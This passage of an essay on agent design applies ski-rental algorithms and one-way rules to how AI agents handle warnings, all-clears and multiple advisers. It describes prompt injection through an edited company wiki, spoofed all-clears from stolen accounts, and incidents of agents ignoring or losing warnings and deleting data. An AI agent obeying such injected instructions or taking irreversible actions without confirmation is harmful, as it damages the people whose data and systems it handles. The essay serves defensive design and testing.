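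*Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) lets the adviser give a probability for every possible length of the fault, and adds a safeguard called the Clamp Policy. The system works out the best repair day if her probabilities are right, then moves it to the nearest day between 10λ and 10/λ. With λ at 0.5, the repair in this example moves from day 2 to day 5. This raises the average cost from 3 to 3.6 if her probabilities are right, but the cost never exceeds 2.9 times the lowest possible cost, however wrong she is. Without the clamp, a fault that lasted exactly two days would cost 5.5 times the lowest possible cost.

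Kim and Fan also developed a random version, which they compared with two adaptations of Kumar and colleagues' random rule that had the same robustness. When the repair cost 50 and the fault lasted either 30 days (70% of the time) or 120 days, the new method cost 4% more than the best plan for those probabilities, while the two adaptations cost about 25% more than that plan. Kim and Fan put the general improvement at roughly 5% to 20%, but their results for two cases where all fault lengths were equally likely show a gain of only about 1%. Detailed probabilities seem to help most when the adviser has a few distinct possibilities in mind, as an engineer diagnosing a fault often does.

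Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, limit the extra cost instead of the multiple. If the repair costs *b* and the advised probabilities are wrong by a distance η (roughly, how many days the forecast is out on average), their method's expected cost exceeds that of the best policy by at most about:

the smaller of max(η, 1) × √*b* and *b* × log *b*

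If a repair costs 100, then, leaving out constants, advice that is wrong by one day adds about 10 to the total cost, and hopeless advice adds about 460. The system doesn't need to know the size of the error, η, in advance. But a system that ignored the advice could keep its extra cost below 100, so this design gives only weak protection against hopeless advice.

### When the loss is permanent

All these guarantees limit only the total cost. They work because each day of the workaround costs 1 and the system can change its mind the next day. Suppose each day with the fault also carried a 1% chance of destroying the only copy of the customer orders. A system that believed a false reassurance and waited until day 20 to act would have a 17% chance of losing the orders first. A guarantee of paying no more than three times the best cost doesn't protect against that loss, because it is a trap, meaning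 the system can't recover from it.

Decisions can be final, as long as none of them is disastrous. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover*, Lu, Ren and Liu (2026) prove the same 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ limits for a problem that resembles placing monitoring devices on a road network. Every road needs a device at one end or the other, junctions appear one at a time, and the system can never remove a device. The advice recommends which end to use. Bad advice can make the system buy too many devices, but every road is still monitored because a device at either end covers it.

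This suggests that, when actions can be dangerous, designers should first limit the adviser's influence to safe choices. Bad advice can then make the system slow or wasteful, but can't lead it into a trap.

### Warnings that can only add caution

A one-way rule limits the damage from bad warnings. An unverified message may make the system pause or choose a more reversible action, but it can never authorize a riskier one. For example, a system about to delete a table would pause if an unknown sender wrote "Stop, that table is live," but it would not resume if an unknown sender wrote "It's fine, carry on."

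Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which calls for less wariness towards requests for caution, includes a small example of this. A company has allowed Claude to swear in its product, but a message in the user's part of the conversation, claiming to come from that company, asks Claude not to. Claude can comply without checking who sent the message, because it would do the same if the user had asked. More generally, a system doesn't need to know who sent a request if even the least trusted possible sender would be entitled to make it.

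The rule has to depend on the requested action, not on how the message sounds. "That table is leaking customer data, delete it now" is worded as a warning, but deleting the table is irreversible. The agent may cut off access to the table, since it can restore access later, but it must not delete the table.

A one-way rule would also have helped the two agents that were falsely told their owner's account had been stolen. Without obeying the person who sent the claim, they could have stopped taking irreversible orders from that account until they reached the owner some other way. This would have delayed the owner briefly, but a thief could have done little if the claim had been true.

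Pausing isn't always the safe choice. A car shouldn't stop on a level crossing because a stranger shouts at it, and pausing a security update leaves the vulnerability unpatched. Designers therefore have to choose a safe fallback for each kind of task in advance. Anthropic's constitution describes pausing as a "null action" that will rarely be harmful, but it asks Claude to comply with requests to pause in Anthropic's name only if they genuinely come from Anthropic. It also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe.

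The main weakness of a one-way rule is that anyone who can reach the channel can stop the work. With the made-up costs from the first section, an hour's pause costs $500, so an intruder who sends a false warning every hour costs the company $12,000 a day. In the security hole example, each hour costs $150,000.

Designers can limit this in several ways, each of which has its own weakness:

- **Scope.** A warning about one table should hold up work on that table, not the whole update. This requires the agent to know which steps depend on the table.
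- **Time limits.** A pause can lapse after an hour if nobody confirms the warning and the agent's own checks find nothing. But the warning may be right and the engineer may be in a meeting, so when the limit expires, the agent should resume only work that it can undo. It could rename the table, for example, and leave the deletion for later.
- **Escalation.** If the agent can't settle the matter, it asks somebody else, ideally a person the sender can't influence.
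- **Allowances.** Each account might get three unconfirmed pauses a week, which at $500 each limits the damage to $1,500. But an intruder could use up the engineer's allowance just before the deletion she would have warned about. A warning beyond the allowance should therefore go to a person instead of being ignored.

Deciding when to escalate is another ski rental problem. Suppose a pause costs $500 an hour and waking an administrator, who can settle the question at once, costs $1,000. The agent doesn't know when the engineer will reply. If it wakes the administrator after two hours, when the pause has cost as much as the call would, the total cost is never more than twice the lowest possible.

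An intruder who can't release a paused action directly may instead send an all-clear in the engineer's name. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by the internet security company Cloudflare for controlling what agents can access, includes a "Trust Ratchet" that would prevent this. When an event that the designers have declared in advance occurs, software removes some of the agent's capabilities, and they return only in a newly authorised task. If an adviser's warning were one of these events, no later message could undo its effect within the same task. But a false warning would be just as hard to undo, so designers should probably reserve the ratchet for dangerous capabilities, such as permission to delete.

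### Several advisers

An agent can also ask more than one person. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of changes to a company's servers are dangerous. Three engineers see every change, each with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. The agent can pause when any one of them warns, or require two or three warnings.

| The agent pauses when | Dangers caught | False alarms | Chance of danger when it pauses |
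|---|---|---|---|
| Its only adviser warns | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Any one of three warns | 99.2% | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| At least two of three warn | 89.6% | 2.8% | 24% |
| All three warn | 51.2% | 0.1% | 84% |

Stopping the work only when two engineers in a group warn against it catches more dangers and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one engineer. Stopping when any one of them gives a warning catches nearly every danger but interrupts more than a quarter of harmless changes.

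Suppose an outage does 50 times as much harm as a pause. Counting the harm of one pause as 1, the average loss per change is 0.09 if the agent pauses when at least two of three advisers warn it, 0.28 if it pauses when any one of the three does, and 0.21 if it has a single adviser. Pausing for any one warning becomes better than requiring two only when an outage does more than about 250 times as much harm as a pause. So the agent might require two warnings to pause an ordinary settings change, but only one to pause a deletion.

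This threshold is high because when an engineer looks at a change and doesn't warn, that is evidence the change is safe. If one engineer warns and two others have looked at the same change and said nothing, the chance of danger is 0.4%, lower than the original 1%. If the other two haven't looked, it is 7.5%. An agent that counts warnings without recording who saw the change will treat these two cases the same.

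The gain also disappears if the engineers rely on the same source. Suppose all three judge changes by reading the same notes and always reach the same conclusion. Whichever rule the agent uses, it now catches 80% of dangers with 10% false alarms, the same as with one adviser. If the notes leave out the other 20% of dangers, more engineers reading the same notes would miss them too.

An agent that treats three advisers as independent when they are not may be worse off than with one adviser, because their agreement makes it overconfident. If all three warn, it puts the chance of danger at 84% when the true figure is 7.5%. If all three are silent, it puts the chance at about 1 in 9,000 when the true figure is about 1 in 450. The second error is more dangerous because it encourages the agent to go ahead.

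Partial overlap causes some of the same harm as full overlap. If the engineers rely on the notes in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, requiring two warnings catches 85% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, more than double what it would be if they always judged independently.

To keep advisers independent, designers can give them different evidence. One engineer might read the database's activity log, another might ask the teams that use the table, and only the third would rely on the notes. The agent should also collect each engineer's opinion before that engineer sees the others' opinions or the agent's summary.

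A group gives some protection against a single compromised member. If the agent halts only after two warnings, an intruder who controls one account can't halt it alone. But the intruder can raise the false-alarm rate from 2.8% to 19% by always warning, because a mistaken warning from either of the other two members is then enough to halt the agent. The intruder can instead lower the share of dangers caught from 89.6% to 64% by always staying silent.

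The consistency and robustness approach also extends to groups of advisers. *Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020) gives rules with both kinds of guarantee for a system that receives several predictions, though these come from machine-learning models rather than people.

### Checking who sent the message

Under a one-way rule, the agent can pause without knowing who sent a warning. It needs to check the sender's identity before it acts on a message that would lift a restriction, such as an all-clear.

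In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that when it is unclear where an instruction came from, they should err on the side of asking the user to confirm before any action that could do harm. In one example, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has edited the page so that its instructions are to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out that this is suspicious and ask the user whether to go ahead.

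This works because the wiki and the user are separate channels, so an attacker who controls one may not control the other. It gives no protection if the user's account is stolen, so when agents messaged their owner's chat account, the reply gave them no useful information.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the engineer's account is stolen, and phones her on a number that the company recorded in advance. She answers and confirms 90% of the time if the message is hers. A thief who has her account also controls her phone 2% of the time, and confirms if so. The chance that the account is stolen then changes as follows:

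after a confirmation: 0.05 × 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.1%

after no confirmation: 0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%

These figures are invented, but they show that an unanswered call is also evidence. An agent that treats it as neutral and goes ahead loses the benefit of the check. The company must also record the phone number beforehand, because an impostor will supply their own.

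Phone calls take up people's time, so if an agent phoned about every message, people would soon get tired and approve without much thought, as they do when an agent constantly asks for permission. Under a one-way rule, the agent calls only about risky all-clears, not ordinary pauses. Cloudflare's design likewise reserves human approval for decisions that warrant it.

### Keeping records

An agent needs records of warnings partly because warnings can drop out of its context. Summer Yue said this was how her instruction to ask first was lost. OpenAI notes that users may not know which parts of a long ChatGPT conversation are still in the model's context. If software stores each open warning outside the conversation and adds it back before any action on the table it concerns, the warning no longer depends on the model's memory.

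A useful record contains the message, the channel it came through, which advisers saw the change, what the agent knew and did at the time, and what happened later. Ordinary software should write it, because an agent's own account of why it ignored a warning may be incomplete or wrong.

Cloudflare's system logs an agent's activity directly and uses the log to propose wider or narrower permissions. Proposals go through review, and approved changes apply only to tasks that start later.

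Designers could likewise let trust in an adviser fall immediately but rise only between tasks, after somebody has reviewed the record. A filter like Robinson and colleagues' updates trust after every suggestion, so a patient attacker can earn trust with a few good suggestions and then exploit it. Requiring a review between tasks would make this take much longer.

### Rehearsing warnings

Records can't show how an agent would respond to a warning that nobody has yet sent, and real emergencies are too rare to learn from. Companies can test the agent by planting warnings. Anthropic used a similar method to test people, planting dangerous commands.

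For the deployment agent, a company could copy the database to a test server and run at least four kinds of rehearsal:

| Planted message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A true warning, with a reason missing from the notes | Stop and check |
| A false warning | Stop briefly, find nothing and resume |
| An all-clear from a stolen account | Refuse to delete until it has confirmation through another channel |
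| A genuine all-clear, confirmed by phone | Go ahead |

The last row matters because an agent that never resumes would pass the other tests that reward caution. The messages should also arrive at awkward moments, such as halfway through a batch of deletions, and through the channels people use in practice. Such a rehearsal might have revealed whether Yue's typed commands could reach her agent while it was working. The company should measure the time from message to halt as well as the outcome, since the PocketOS agent did its damage in only nine seconds.

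A few successful tests can't show that an agent reliably heeds true warnings. If it heeds 20 out of 20, its real failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Running that many tests is practical for software on a test server, but the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

Messages planted in a rehearsal must stay out of the advisers' records. If a planted false warning carries an engineer's name and the agent counts it against her, the agent will be less likely to believe her next real warning.
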